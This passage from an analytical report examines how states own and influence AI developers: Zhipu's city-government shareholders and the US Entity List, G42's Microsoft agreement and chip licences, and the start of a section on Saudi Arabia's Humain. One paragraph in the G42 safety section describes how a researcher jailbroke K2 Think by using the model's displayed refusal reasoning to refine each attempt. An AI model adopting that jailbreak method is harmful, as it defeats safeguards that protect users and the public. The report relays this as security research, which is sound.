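| Wuqing district, Tianjin (two-thirds of the fund) | December 2024 | 950 | 3.57% | Private firm |
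| Haidian district, Beijing | December 2024 | 500 | 1.88% | The district |
| Zhuhai city | May 2025 | 500 | 1.88% | The city |
| Pudong district, Shanghai | May 2025 | 500 | 1.88% | Private firm |
| Beijing city | November 2024, May 2025 | 400 | 1.81% | The city, with the venture firm Qiming |
| Hangzhou city | May 2025 | 350 | 1.31% | The city |
| Daxing district, Beijing | December 2024 | 300 | 1.13% | The district |
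| Chengdu High-tech Zone | May 2025 | 300 | 1.13% | The zone |
| National Social Security Fund, a pension reserve | August 2024 to May 2025 | 229 | 1.52% | Legend Capital, a private firm |
| Hunan province | About 2021 to 2024 | 106 | 1.87% | Fortune Capital, which the province controls |
| Aramco, the Saudi state oil company | November 2024 | 213 | 1.13% | Aramco's venture arm |

The first eight rows list local government shareholders in six cities. Together they paid 3.8 billion yuan, 45 percent of the 8.36 billion that Zhipu raised before listing, and held about 14.6 percent of the company when trading began. Most of their money came in the final round, from December 2024 to May 2025, when they supplied 3.6 billion of the 4.4 billion yuan raised. In all the earlier rounds, they had supplied 200 million out of about 4 billion.

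These cities bought shares in Zhipu when it was already worth 12 to 20 billion yuan, after the private investors Legend Capital, Qiming, the delivery company Meituan, Alibaba's affiliate Ant Group and Tencent. Beraja and colleagues found that when an AI firm has both government and private investors, the government usually invests first. Chen reports that President Xi Jinping told financiers in July 2026 to "invest early, invest small", which is close to the opposite of what these cities had done.

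### Votes and lapsed rights

Zhipu's founders control the largest block of votes. They and two employee shareholding partnerships have signed an agreement to act together, and the group held 30.22 percent at listing. The chairman, Liu Debing, manages three partnerships that together own nearly 23 percent of the company. Employees with interests in two of these partnerships receive the economic benefit, while Liu casts the votes.

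The group's 30 percent is more than a third of the votes cast when turnout is below about 91 percent, which lets it block a major change alone. The eight local funds could block one only if turnout fell below 44 percent and all eight voted against it.

The state's share of the capital also differs from its share of the votes. Private managers run the Tianjin and Pudong funds, and the manager of the fund with the largest state-linked stake in Zhipu put in 0.2 percent of that fund's capital. Without those two funds, local governments manage about 9 percent of the votes, part of it jointly with Qiming. In Hunan, by contrast, the province controls the manager, which put in 4.25 percent of its main fund's capital and votes the fund's whole stake.

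Before the listing, investors had the usual venture-capital protections: information rights, first claim on new shares and on shares that others sold, protection against dilution, priority if the company was sold or wound up, a right to make Zhipu buy back their shares, and a right to nominate directors. Under an agreement of 27 June 2025, these rights ended in two steps. The buyback rights ended just before Zhipu applied to list, but would have returned if the company had withdrawn its application, been refused, or failed to list within twelve months. The other rights ended automatically on the listing day.

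Zhipu therefore had until the middle of 2026 to list or face repayment demands from the investors who had just funded it. Kwan and Wang describe the same pressure in guidance-fund contracts generally, and it led Zhipu to list by the deadline. Private investors had repayment rights too, so the case shows more about how venture contracts affect a company than about how state ownership does.

The prospectus identifies only one director as an investor's nominee, Li Jiaqing, whom Legend Capital chose. Legend also manages the pension reserve's stake, but the reserve is a limited partner and did not name him. No state shareholder has kept a contractual right to a board seat. The terms include no power like that of the state director at ByteDance's subsidiary, who approves the editor in chief.

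The state can also influence Zhipu's founders through their employer. Tang Jie, who co-founded the company and held 6.1 percent of it at listing, is a Tsinghua professor. A university can affect a professor's outside work, laboratory and students without owning a share of his company.

### What the cities received

The best evidence of a bargain between Zhipu and its city-government shareholders comes from two subsidiaries. Zhipu registered one in Tianjin on 25 October 2024 with a capital of 950 million yuan, and in December the Tianjin fund invested exactly 950 million in Zhipu. It had registered the other in Beijing in September with a capital of 300 million, the same amount that Daxing district invested that December. The Beijing match could be a coincidence, since 300 million is a round number. The Tianjin match is hard to explain unless the fund wanted its money to go into a local company,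 which amounts to a reinvestment quota of one yuan for every yuan invested. Shareholders can pay in registered capital over several years, so we cannot tell from the match how much Zhipu has spent in Tianjin or how many people it employs there.

Other cities were open about wanting local business. Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu announced their investments within about three weeks in March 2025, and Zhipu said the Hangzhou money would help it serve companies in Zhejiang province and the Yangtze delta. In July 2025 two state companies in Pudong pledged 1 billion yuan, and Zhipu spoke of building AI infrastructure with partners in Shanghai. The two companies' fund had paid half of that amount by the time Zhipu listed.

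The cities also wanted credit for the listing. The Beijing government's *'Global LLM First–Mover' Goes to Beijing* (2026) presents it as proof that the city is among the global leaders in the field. The Nantong government's *Baoyue Lake FoF celebrates IPO milestone* (2026) describes it as the first listing in the portfolio of a two-year-old district fund. That fund is not on the list of Zhipu's shareholders, so it presumably invested through another fund, which would put it at least one step further from any influence over the company.

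The cities did well financially. Investors in the final round paid 60.52 yuan a share, and the listing price was about 105 yuan, a gain of 74 percent in seven to thirteen months. They could not take the profit immediately, because Chinese law bars existing shareholders from selling for a year after the listing.

Hong Kong's government helped Zhipu but did not appear among its shareholders. Its technology park, Cyberport, gives the company a base, and Liu thanked the government and the park on the day of the listing, according to Cyberport's *數碼港企業智譜港交所上市成「全球大模型第一股」市值破 528 億* (2026).

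### Customers at home

Zhipu earns most of its money by installing models on customers' own computers. Its revenue grew by 131.9 percent in 2025 to about 725 million yuan, according to Mo and Chen's *China's Zhipu posts 132% rise in annual revenue on AI boom*. On-site installation appeals to government offices and state enterprises, which often cannot send their data to an outside cloud. For one city's public transport, for example, Zhipu built a model that monitors passenger numbers and predicts when buses will arrive.

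The Exchange Asia's *China's AI Firm Zhipu Rises On Debut But Trails Hardware Peers* reports that Zhipu's backers, among them local government funds, helped it win contracts with state-owned enterprises. This is plausible, but the local funds' help can explain only a limited part of Zhipu's revenue growth. Revenue more than doubled in both 2023 and 2024, and the funds made nearly all their investments in or after December 2024.

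The share of Zhipu's revenue that comes from the state is hard to establish. The company groups its institutional customers by industry, such as technology, public services, finance, manufacturing and energy. Chinese state enterprises operate in all of these, so counting only "public services" would miss state banks and power companies. Zhipu's biggest customer provided 19 percent of revenue in 2024 and 11 percent in the first half of 2025, and its five biggest together provided 45.5 percent and 40 percent in the same periods.

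### National systems abroad

Zhipu also sells to foreign governments that want a "sovereign" AI system, one that runs on computers in their own country and under their control. In June 2025 OpenAI wrote that Zhipu was offering such systems, together with Huawei hardware, to governments and state firms in Malaysia, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kenya. OpenAI argued that the aim was to establish Chinese systems and standards in these markets before Western rivals arrived.

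OpenAI sells a competing programme to governments, so it had a commercial interest in this description, and one of its figures looks wrong. It put state-backed investment in Zhipu at more than 1.4 billion dollars, about 10 billion yuan, but Zhipu had raised only 8.36 billion yuan from all its investors. The eight local funds invested 3.8 billion yuan, roughly 530 million dollars, and even a generous count that includes the pension reserve, Hunan and Aramco reaches only about 600 million dollars.

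Selling abroad supports Beijing's diplomacy, but it also helps Zhipu, which loses money in a crowded home market. Wang names Zhipu among eight Chinese developers that are finding foreign customers, alongside DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, whose dealings with the state differ widely. The city funds held no rights concerning exports.

### The Entity List

On 15 January 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that it was adding Zhipu and nine subsidiaries to its Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to provide American technology to organisations on the list. The department said that the companies advanced China's military modernisation by developing and integrating advanced AI research. It did not publish the evidence, and it did not cite Zhipu's ownership among its stated grounds.

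Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis and that the company strongly opposed it. It said it had mastered the core technology at every stage of building a large model, so the listing would not substantially affect its business.

The second claim is easier to assess than the first. Washington had already barred sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to all Chinese companies, so the additional loss was in less advanced chips, other equipment and software. Zhipu kept releasing competitive models, and in January 2026 it published an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Chinese hardware. But its prospectus warned investors that it depended on outside computing suppliers. Zhipu also made its own export-control rules for the whole group "in abundance of caution", so it evidently sees some risk.

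The designation restricts what Americans may sell to Zhipu but does not itself forbid them to own its shares. The January listing nevertheless excluded American investors. By July 2026 Zhipu, listed as Knowledge Atlas Technology, was offering shares to large American institutions under an exemption from the usual registration rules.

American restrictions may have helped to sustain the state's buying and increase its role in the company. US rules on investment in Chinese AI took effect in the same month as the designation, when private money was already scarce, and local governments put in 1.85 billion yuan in May 2025. But the restrictions cannot have started the buying, because local governments had already put in 1.75 billion yuan in December 2024, before either measure applied.

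### Safety

Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, six months before the first local fund invested. It promised a frontier safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, but METR does not list one from Zhipu.

Zhipu told investors that its GLM-4.5 model ranked third in the world, and first among open models, in a July 2025 comparison across twelve benchmarks. That ranking would make it hard for Zhipu to argue that its models are too weak to fall under the commitments.

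The company reports limited safety testing of its models. Its 2024 paper on the GLM-4 family and its 2025 paper on GLM-4.5 both give results on SafetyBench, a set of more than 11,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as bias, illegal activity, privacy and mental health. GLM-4 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and slightly worse than OpenAI's GPT-4 models. GLM-4.5 scored about 90 percent overall, with its lowest score on unfairness and bias.

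SafetyBench measures whether a model can pick the safe answer from a list, so a model could score perfectly and still explain how to make a weapon if a user phrased the request cleverly. The test also has close ties to Zhipu. Its authors include Tang Jie and Minlie Huang, a Tsinghua professor. In September 2023, the month SafetyBench appeared, Huang and other shareholders agreed to sell Zhipu about 95 percent of an AI start-up, Beijing Lingxin Intelligent, for 73 million yuan. An outside evaluator would be more convincing, though these ties do not make the scores false.

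The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Zhipu an F in its July 2025 safety index and a D in December. DeepSeek, which had no state shareholder at the time, received the same grades both times, so the index gives no reason to credit Zhipu's new owners with its improvement.

### Open weights

Zhipu published weights long before a city owned any of its shares, and its licences became freer over time.

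| Model | Released | Weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | On application | Research only |
| ChatGLM-6B | March 2023 | Open | Research; later also commercial use after registration |
| GLM-4 and GLM-4-Plus | 2024 | Closed, apart from a small version | Paid access |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | Open | MIT |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Open | MIT |

Zhipu kept its best models closed in 2024, took 3.6 billion yuan from local governments, and then released its next flagship model under one of the most permissive licences available. Someone looking only at Zhipu could conclude that state owners had made it more open.

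DeepSeek's success with R1 in January 2025 explains Zhipu's open releases better than state ownership does, because other Chinese developers changed course in the same months. Baidu, whose parent company has no state shareholder, had long defended closed models but released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2 in July, before the National AI Industry Investment Fund invested in the company. Open weights also suit Zhipu's business, since a bank can try a model for free and then pay Zhipu to install and adapt it.

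### Eight small owners or one large one

If one government had bought all eight stakes, it would have been the second-largest voting bloc, with about half as many votes as the founders. It could also have called a special shareholders' meeting, which requires 10 percent, more than any of the eight holds. Zhipu became a joint-stock company in March 2025, so a shareholder must have held 3 percent for 180 days to ask to inspect its account books. Only the Tianjin fund's stake was large enough. The AI fund can ask to inspect DeepSeek's books with about 0.4 percent because DeepSeek is a limited liability company.

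The law lets shareholders combine their stakes to reach these thresholds, so the main obstacle is that the cities' interests conflict. Each would like the next research centre for itself. Under Bebchuk and colleagues' formula, an owner with 1.88 percent of the cash flow gains from a decision that costs the company up to 52 times the owner's private benefit, while for a single owner with 14.6 percent the multiple is about six. Small owners therefore have worse incentives but less power to act on them, except when the company needs their money, which is probably when Tianjin obtained its subsidiary.

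Safety is the request that small shareholders have least reason to make. If Pudong pushed Zhipu to publish a safety framework, everyone would share the benefit, whereas a Zhipu office in Pudong would benefit Pudong itself. A single national owner would have more reason to ask for safety measures, but it could also more easily insist on political content limits or a closed model.

The central government could still coordinate the eight shareholders if it cared enough. But it would hardly need their 14.6 percent of the votes, because it could also use the internet regulator, which had to clear Zhipu's chatbot before its public launch in 2023.

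The cities do agree on a stock-market sale. Almost two-thirds of their shares are of a class that does not trade in Hong Kong, and a second listing in Shanghai would let them sell these. Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) reports that Zhipu plans to raise 15 billion yuan there. The one-year ban on sales ends in January 2027, and a city that sells soon afterwards will have held its voting rights for only about two years.

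## G42 and Abu Dhabi's state AI developers

In Abu Dhabi, the richest of the seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the same few men run the investment funds, the government departments and the main AI company, G42. Control is more concentrated than at Zhipu, where eight city governments each hold a small stake and want different things from the company. G42 builds data centres, sells cloud services and develops models. Two public bodies also train models: the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre, and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI).

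### Shares and posts

G42 seldom discloses figures about its equity, but Middle East AI News' *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42* lists its shareholders in order of arrival. The company started in 2018 under Royal Group, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan's conglomerate. The sovereign wealth fund Mubadala took a stake in 2020, the American private-equity firm Silver Lake invested $800 million in 2021, and Microsoft followed in 2024. Mubadala had put $2 billion into a Silver Lake technology fund a few months before Silver Lake invested in G42, so some of G42's first American investment may have come from Abu Dhabi.

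Middle East Eye describes G42 as a company owned by Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and brother of the UAE's president. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) calls it state-run but also mentions its "royal owner". Royal and state ownership are hard to separate in a monarchy, and Mubadala's stake makes G42 a state-backed developer under either description.

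The Abu Dhabi Media Office named seven people on G42's board at the end of 2025:

| Director | Main posts elsewhere |
|---|---|
| Sheikh Tahnoon (chairman) | National security adviser; chairman of MGX, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority and First Abu Dhabi Bank |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak | Chief executive of Mubadala; chairman of MBZUAI's trustees |
| Jassem Al Zaabi | Chairman of Abu Dhabi's finance department |
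| Peng Xiao | Chief executive of G42 |
| Brad Smith | President of Microsoft |
| Egon Durban | Co-chief executive of Silver Lake |
| Martin Edelman | American lawyer |

Two of the seven represent American investors and could not outvote the other five. Mubadala, G42 and the emirate's AI council founded the investment company MGX in 2024, and the four men at the top of the table joined its first board. Tahnoon also chairs the council, which sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy.

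Tahnoon often has a post on both sides of a transaction. The telecoms company e& sold its 40 percent stake in Khazna, G42's data-centre company, for 2.2 billion dollars, and MEED reports that MGX and Silver Lake then became minority shareholders. Tahnoon chaired both MGX and G42, Khazna's majority owner. First Abu Dhabi Bank, which he also chairs, agreed in 2024 to use a data-control platform from G42's cloud subsidiary, Core42.

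The size of Mubadala's stake in G42 has little effect on who controls the company. Whether Mubadala owned 5 percent or 50 percent would change how the profits are divided, but Tahnoon, the national security adviser, would still chair the board and could still ask his brother to settle a dispute. Bebchuk and colleagues' formula requires the controller's share of the cash flow, which is unknown here. It also requires separating the controller's private benefits from those of the other owners, and nobody outside the family can separate Tahnoon's interests from the state's.

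### Leaving China

US officials spent 2023 deciding whether they could trust G42. The CIA sent Jonny Gannon, an officer for more than two decades, to Abu Dhabi to assess the company, according to a Wall Street Journal account in The Jerusalem Post. He ended up helping the Emiratis address American concerns about China.

Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that US intelligence concluded in 2022 that G42 had passed technology to the Chinese company Huawei, and that this technology later helped to improve two Chinese missiles. G42 calls the allegation "false and defamatory". The Biden administration considered putting G42 on the Entity List, which now includes Zhipu.

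In 2023 G42 reached an understanding with the US Commerce Department. Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024) reports that the company agreed to cut back its presence in China or face possible penalties. In December 2023 Xiao said publicly that G42 could not work with both sides.

*The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the best account of how G42 disposed of its Chinese investments and hardware. A senior G42 representative told CSIS researchers visiting the UAE in late 2024 that the company had sold its stakes in ByteDance, Honor and xFusion in November 2023. It had also scrapped Chinese hardware worth 1.7 to 2 billion dollars, although another representative admitted that much of it had already lost value. Microsoft officials said their own staff had watched workers remove Huawei equipment.

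G42 did remove its Chinese hardware, if Microsoft's staff are right, but its sale of Chinese shares looks less complete. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that G42's Chinese holdings had moved to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company that Tahnoon also oversees. The CSIS researchers found it odd that China did not publicly complain about the hardware's removal, since it has retaliated when other countries removed Chinese equipment.

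The UAE did not cut its other ties with China. Non-oil trade between the two countries reached 82 billion dollars in 2023, and e&, which still owned 40 percent of Khazna, signed a new agreement with Huawei in February 2024. A senior official told the CSIS researchers that the UAE had to decouple "in that isolated part of our economy". The government's general policy was to keep good relations with both the United States and China, but it made an exception for G42, which needed American chips.

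### The Microsoft agreement

Microsoft (2024) announced in April that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake, but did not disclose the stake's size. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and the two companies backed a $1 billion fund to train developers. According to Lim (2024), the White House welcomed the deal because it pushed Huawei out.

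Microsoft and G42 also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they drafted in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. Despite the agreement's name, the governments are not parties to it. The companies have not published the full text. The UAE Embassy's page *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, which presents the UAE's case to Americans, describes binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI.

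CRN's *Microsoft To Invest $1.5B In UAE AI Developer G42*, citing The New York Times, reports that Microsoft may audit how G42 uses its technology, that G42 will stop using Huawei telecoms equipment, and that G42 must ask permission before sharing Microsoft's technology with others. Microsoft's agreement with G42 also requires checks on customers' identities, so that blocked buyers cannot rent what they are not allowed to import.

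Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London if G42 broke its promises. He said the US government would not have to rely on Emirati regulators, because it could press Microsoft, which is subject to American law, to enforce the contract.

Microsoft has rights at G42 far beyond one vote on the board, much as the Chinese state does at ByteDance's subsidiary. The state's special powers come from the subsidiary's bylaws, while Microsoft's come from a contract and from hosting G42's own systems on its cloud.

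Microsoft has a conflict of interest in inspecting G42, because it also profits from G42 as a customer. Microsoft plans to spend 15.2 billion dollars in the UAE between 2023 and the end of the decade, including its investment in G42, according to Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025). An embarrassing audit would put some of that at risk. The CSIS researchers toured a data centre that the two companies share and found no reason to doubt that its security matched ordinary American commercial practice, but they were less sure that this would stop a determined foreign intelligence service.

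### Licences with an expiry date

Since 2023, American exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to the UAE. Officials approved sales to American companies operating there well before they approved any to G42.

| Approved | Recipient | Amount | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| By late 2024 | Microsoft | Equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips | No access for staff of Chinese organisations, among others |
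| 2025 | Microsoft | Equivalent of a further 60,400 A100 chips | Updated security rules |
| October 2025 | Oracle and other American companies | Billions of dollars' worth | Emirati investment in the US |
| November 2025 | G42 | Equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips | Security and reporting rules |
| July 2026 | G42 and Core42 | No limit | Expires 6 April 2027 |

The October approval left G42 waiting, as Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported that month. In November, G42 and Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, received identical licences. The Commerce Department required both companies to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg Government's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025).

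G42 built a compliance system, the Regulated Technology Environment, to win these approvals, and says that it follows US Commerce Department guidelines. The company is also testing what officials call a common operating picture, which would let American officials see how G42 uses its chips. According to the UAE Embassy, software uses cryptography to track every workload on a cluster and continuously checks that only authorised users have access. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, described it to Congress in February 2026 as a voluntary framework. G42 had no legal obligation to take part, but it could hardly have expected more chips if it had refused.

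Deliveries lagged far behind approvals. The UAE's first shipment of advanced Nvidia chips under the partnership arrived on 8 May 2026, six months after G42 received its licence, according to The National (2026). Just Security reports that only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached G42 by July. G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year, and the two governments' May 2025 framework allows the whole country up to 500,000.

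The Commerce Department then changed its rules through *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), which took effect on 10 July. Emirati government agencies and eight American companies and their subsidiaries, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, may now receive advanced chips without a licence. State-owned companies do not qualify automatically, but the rule makes an exception for G42 and Core42 until 6 April 2027. After that they must apply again unless they have "become U.S. companies".

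Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that nobody has defined that phrase. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, and that another option was a new company in the United States. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, which relays the report, argues that each of G42's concessions has gained it only a temporary permission.

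The rule lasts only nine months, while Just Security estimates that connecting a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE took about 22 months before the war. Until April, G42 can import as many chips as Nvidia will sell it, but it cannot safely plan a data centre that opens later.

A majority sale to American investors would show how much control share ownership gives in Abu Dhabi. The new owners could elect a new board, and Tahnoon, the national security adviser, could lose control of a company that runs government systems. Emirati officials would surely ask for guarantees against this, perhaps special voting rights or a contract that keeps the current managers. A company with mostly American shareholders might satisfy the Commerce Department's undefined test even if Tahnoon still controlled it through the board.

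The July rule also weakened American oversight. Earlier licences limited remote access from China, but Just Security notes that those limits no longer apply to purchases that need no licence. The US government gave up detailed conditions on how G42 uses chips but kept a deadline concerning the company's ownership. Congress may restore some of the conditions. Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, reports that lawmakers were pressing in November to add several chip-control bills to the annual defence act.

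Influence has also run from Abu Dhabi to Washington. The UAE has pledged to invest 1.4 trillion dollars in the United States over ten years. Shortly before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, a company linked to Tahnoon bought 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency business. Democratic staff on the Senate Banking Committee have examined that relationship alongside American intelligence warnings about G42. Helberg rejected the suggestion that the purchase won the UAE its chips, and TNW notes that no investigation has found improper conduct. Even so, the United States may not apply its conditions on chip sales evenly when the president's family does business with G42's chairman.

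### Stargate UAE and the war with Iran

Most of the chips are meant for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi. Presidents Trump and Mohamed bin Zayed unveiled the planned 5-gigawatt site in May 2025, with G42 leading the consortium, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Its first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a computing cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI and Oracle to operate.

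By Just Security's figures, 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips use about 100 megawatts of capacity. The 200-megawatt first phase of Stargate UAE therefore needs roughly 70,000 chips, twice the number in G42's November licence. Stargate UAE's full gigawatt needs 350,000, and the whole campus about 1.75 million. At the framework's maximum of 500,000 chips a year, filling the campus would take three and a half years even if all of them went there.

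The United States and Israel attacked Iran in early 2026. Iran retaliated against the Gulf monarchies, and data centres in Bahrain and the UAE were among its first targets. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still down in July. That month, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles again hit the company's data centres in Bahrain. Iran's Revolutionary Guard also released a video threatening the Stargate UAE site.

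A Just Security analysis of the war's effect on data centre economics assumed a six-month construction delay, a 10 percent rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and war insurance at 0.5 percent of capital spending a year. Under these assumptions, a data centre in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States. The insurance alone would cost 150 million dollars a year on a 30-billion-dollar project, the figure TNW gives for Stargate UAE. Before the war, fast construction had been one of the Gulf's main advantages.

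State-backed companies took steps to protect workers during the worst of the fighting and kept working on the campus, the Saudi business daily Al-Eqtisadiah reported in September. An Nvidia executive said in October that the company's plans for the region had "not changed" (Combs (2026), *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). By early December G42 had completed the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, according to Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*. G42 has not published how many chips it has installed, so the buildings may still lack some or all of theirs.

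A private developer might have stopped when the expected returns fell below those in America. Abu Dhabi's leaders see the campus as both an investment and part of a security relationship, so they had reasons to continue that are not in the model. The war also helped them in Washington. Tahnoon approached the White House directly after it began, according to a Wall Street Journal report that TNW cites, and the Commerce Department listed the UAE's support during the war among its reasons for the July rule.

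### Falcon and K2

American officials set conditions on chips, customers and ownership, but largely left model licences to Emirati developers. TII published its Falcon-40B model in May 2023. The original licence charged commercial users a 10 percent royalty on revenue above 1 million dollars. Within days TII replaced it with Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software. The much larger Falcon-180B, which TII trained on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips rented from Amazon, had a more restrictive licence.

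MBZUAI has released far more with its K2 models, which have no connection to Moonshot's Kimi K2.

| Model | Developer | Released | What the public received | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-40B | TII | May 2023 | Weights and a sample of the training text | Apache 2.0 |
| Jais | G42, MBZUAI and the US chipmaker Cerebras | August 2023 | Weights | Apache 2.0 |
| Falcon-180B | TII | September 2023 | Weights | TII's own; selling hosted access needs permission |
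| K2-65B | MBZUAI and partners | May 2024 | Weights, training data, code and intermediate versions | Apache 2.0 |
| Falcon-H1 | TII | May 2025 | Weights, in sizes up to 34 billion parameters | TII's own, with a use policy |
| K2 Think | MBZUAI and G42 | September 2025 | Weights and code | Apache 2.0 |
| K2-V2 | MBZUAI | December 2025 | Weights, training data, code and intermediate versions | Apache 2.0 |

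Researchers can use the training data and intermediate versions to search for the texts that taught a model something and to see when in training an ability appeared. DeepSeek and Zhipu publish less.

The same state backs all of these developers, so their differences in openness come from their work rather than their ownership. A university gains from publishing, whereas TII wanted to stop other companies from selling access to its largest model. None of the developers has a chatbot business that free weights would undercut, and a small country can win attention by giving models away. This fits both the politician's and the market-position explanations of openness.

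K2 Think also shows a limit of American influence. MBZUAI and G42 built it on Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba, nearly two years after G42 began to cut its Chinese ties and two months before it received its chip licence. Qwen's weights were free to download, so the developers did not need Alibaba's cooperation. A later version of K2 Think uses MBZUAI's own K2-V2.

### G42's safety framework

G42 published its frontier safety framework in February 2025, as it had promised at the Seoul summit. The framework sets thresholds for two capabilities, helping someone create a biological threat and carrying out offensive cyber operations. When testing suggests that a model has reached a threshold, G42 is supposed to apply stronger protections before deploying it. The framework has four levels of deployment protections, such as filters and defences against jailbreaks, and four levels of security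 for model weights. An internal governance board oversees the process.

This is more than most state-backed developers offer. But no results from testing a G42 model against these thresholds seem to be public, and G42's own models have been well behind the frontier. K2 Think has only 32 billion parameters. Its developers reported results on refusals, jailbreaks and cybersecurity, and the model did worst on cybersecurity and data protection, but they did not rate it on the framework's scale.

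Within hours of K2 Think's release, a researcher at the security company Adversa AI got around its safeguards. The model displayed its reasoning, including the rules it had applied in refusing a request, and he used each refusal to improve his next attempt. This openness made the attack easier, but it also let an outsider find the weakness quickly.

TII signed the same Seoul commitments as G42 and trained Abu Dhabi's best-known models, yet METR lists no framework from it. Both organisations belong to the same state, but G42 had an American technology company on its board, was waiting for chip licences and needed to look trustworthy to American officials, while TII could rent computing power from Amazon. This supports the idea that a foreign supplier shaped G42's conduct more than Abu Dhabi's own commitments did, since Abu Dhabi made the same promise through TII and did not keep it. However,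 two organisations are a small sample, and G42 also has many more lawyers and compliance staff, which may explain some of the difference.

### Government services and surveillance

G42's largest public role is in Abu Dhabi, where Core42 runs a cloud for the government on Azure, with added controls over where data goes and who can see it. The Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement credits the emirate's services app, TAMM, with cutting visits to government offices by 90 percent, and Xiao has spoken of Abu Dhabi becoming the first fully "AI-native" government. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed its own agreements on public-sector uses in Abu Dhabi in autumn 2026. Since July, American and Emirati officers have run a joint military task force on AI.

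One concern is that a government could also use such systems to monitor its critics. The CSIS paper cites a Wired investigation of DarkMatter, a state-controlled company that hacked and monitored journalists, human rights activists and opponents of the government. DarkMatter dissolved after a scandal in 2019, and G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of it. Xiao had previously run Pegasus, a DarkMatter subsidiary. Associated Press (2024) also mentions G42's ties to a phone app that critics identified as spyware, and allegations that the company might have secretly gathered Americans' genetic material for China.

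The app was ToTok, a free messaging service that spread quickly in the UAE, which blocked calls on WhatsApp and Skype. Apple and Google removed it from their stores in December 2019 after The New York Times reported that Emirati intelligence used it to track users' conversations and movements. ToTok's founders denied spying, and the UAE's telecoms regulator replied that the law prohibited unlawful interception. G42 has denied the genetic-data claims. More recently, Emirati officials have responded to doubts about G42 by pointing to the Microsoft agreement and the common operating picture.

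Those answers address American fears better than they address Emirati ones. The common operating picture exists to catch users who break export rules, such as a Chinese company renting chips under a false name. An Emirati security agency that searched for a dissident's messages would be an authorised user. Under the chip licences, American officials had no obvious reason to object to such a search, and since July 2026 the rules have let Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, buy the chips without a licence.

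Microsoft's contract is the more likely restraint, because it covers responsible use of AI and allows audits. Microsoft has acted against a government customer before. In September 2025 it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit that had used Azure to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls, after The Guardian and two partner outlets exposed the project. Such reporting may be harder in the UAE, where DarkMatter's targets included journalists.

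## Humain, the Saudi state's AI company

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), created Humain in May 2025 to build data centres, rent out computing power and develop AI models in Arabic. Its counterpart G42 has two American investors on its board, but Humain has no foreign company among its shareholders and almost no private money in its equity.

### Two shareholders, one owner

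PIF announced Humain on 12 May 2025, the day before Donald Trump arrived in Riyadh. PIF's *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025) names Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister and chairs PIF, as chairman. The chief executive is Tareq Amin, who previously ran Aramco's digital subsidiary. Gulf Business' *New PIF company* (2025) described Humain at the time as wholly owned by PIF.

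In October 2025 PIF agreed to let Aramco, the state oil company, buy a stake in Humain. Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) reports that the deal closed on 1 November 2026. PIF kept 51 percent and Aramco took 49 percent.

The state's effective share depends on who owns Aramco. According to Saudi Aramco's *Annual Report 2025*, the government directly held 81.48 percent at the end of that year, PIF and its companies held 16 percent, and the public held 2.48 percent. The state's share of Humain is therefore

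$$0.51 + 0.49 \times (0.8148 + 0.1600) \approx 0.988.$$

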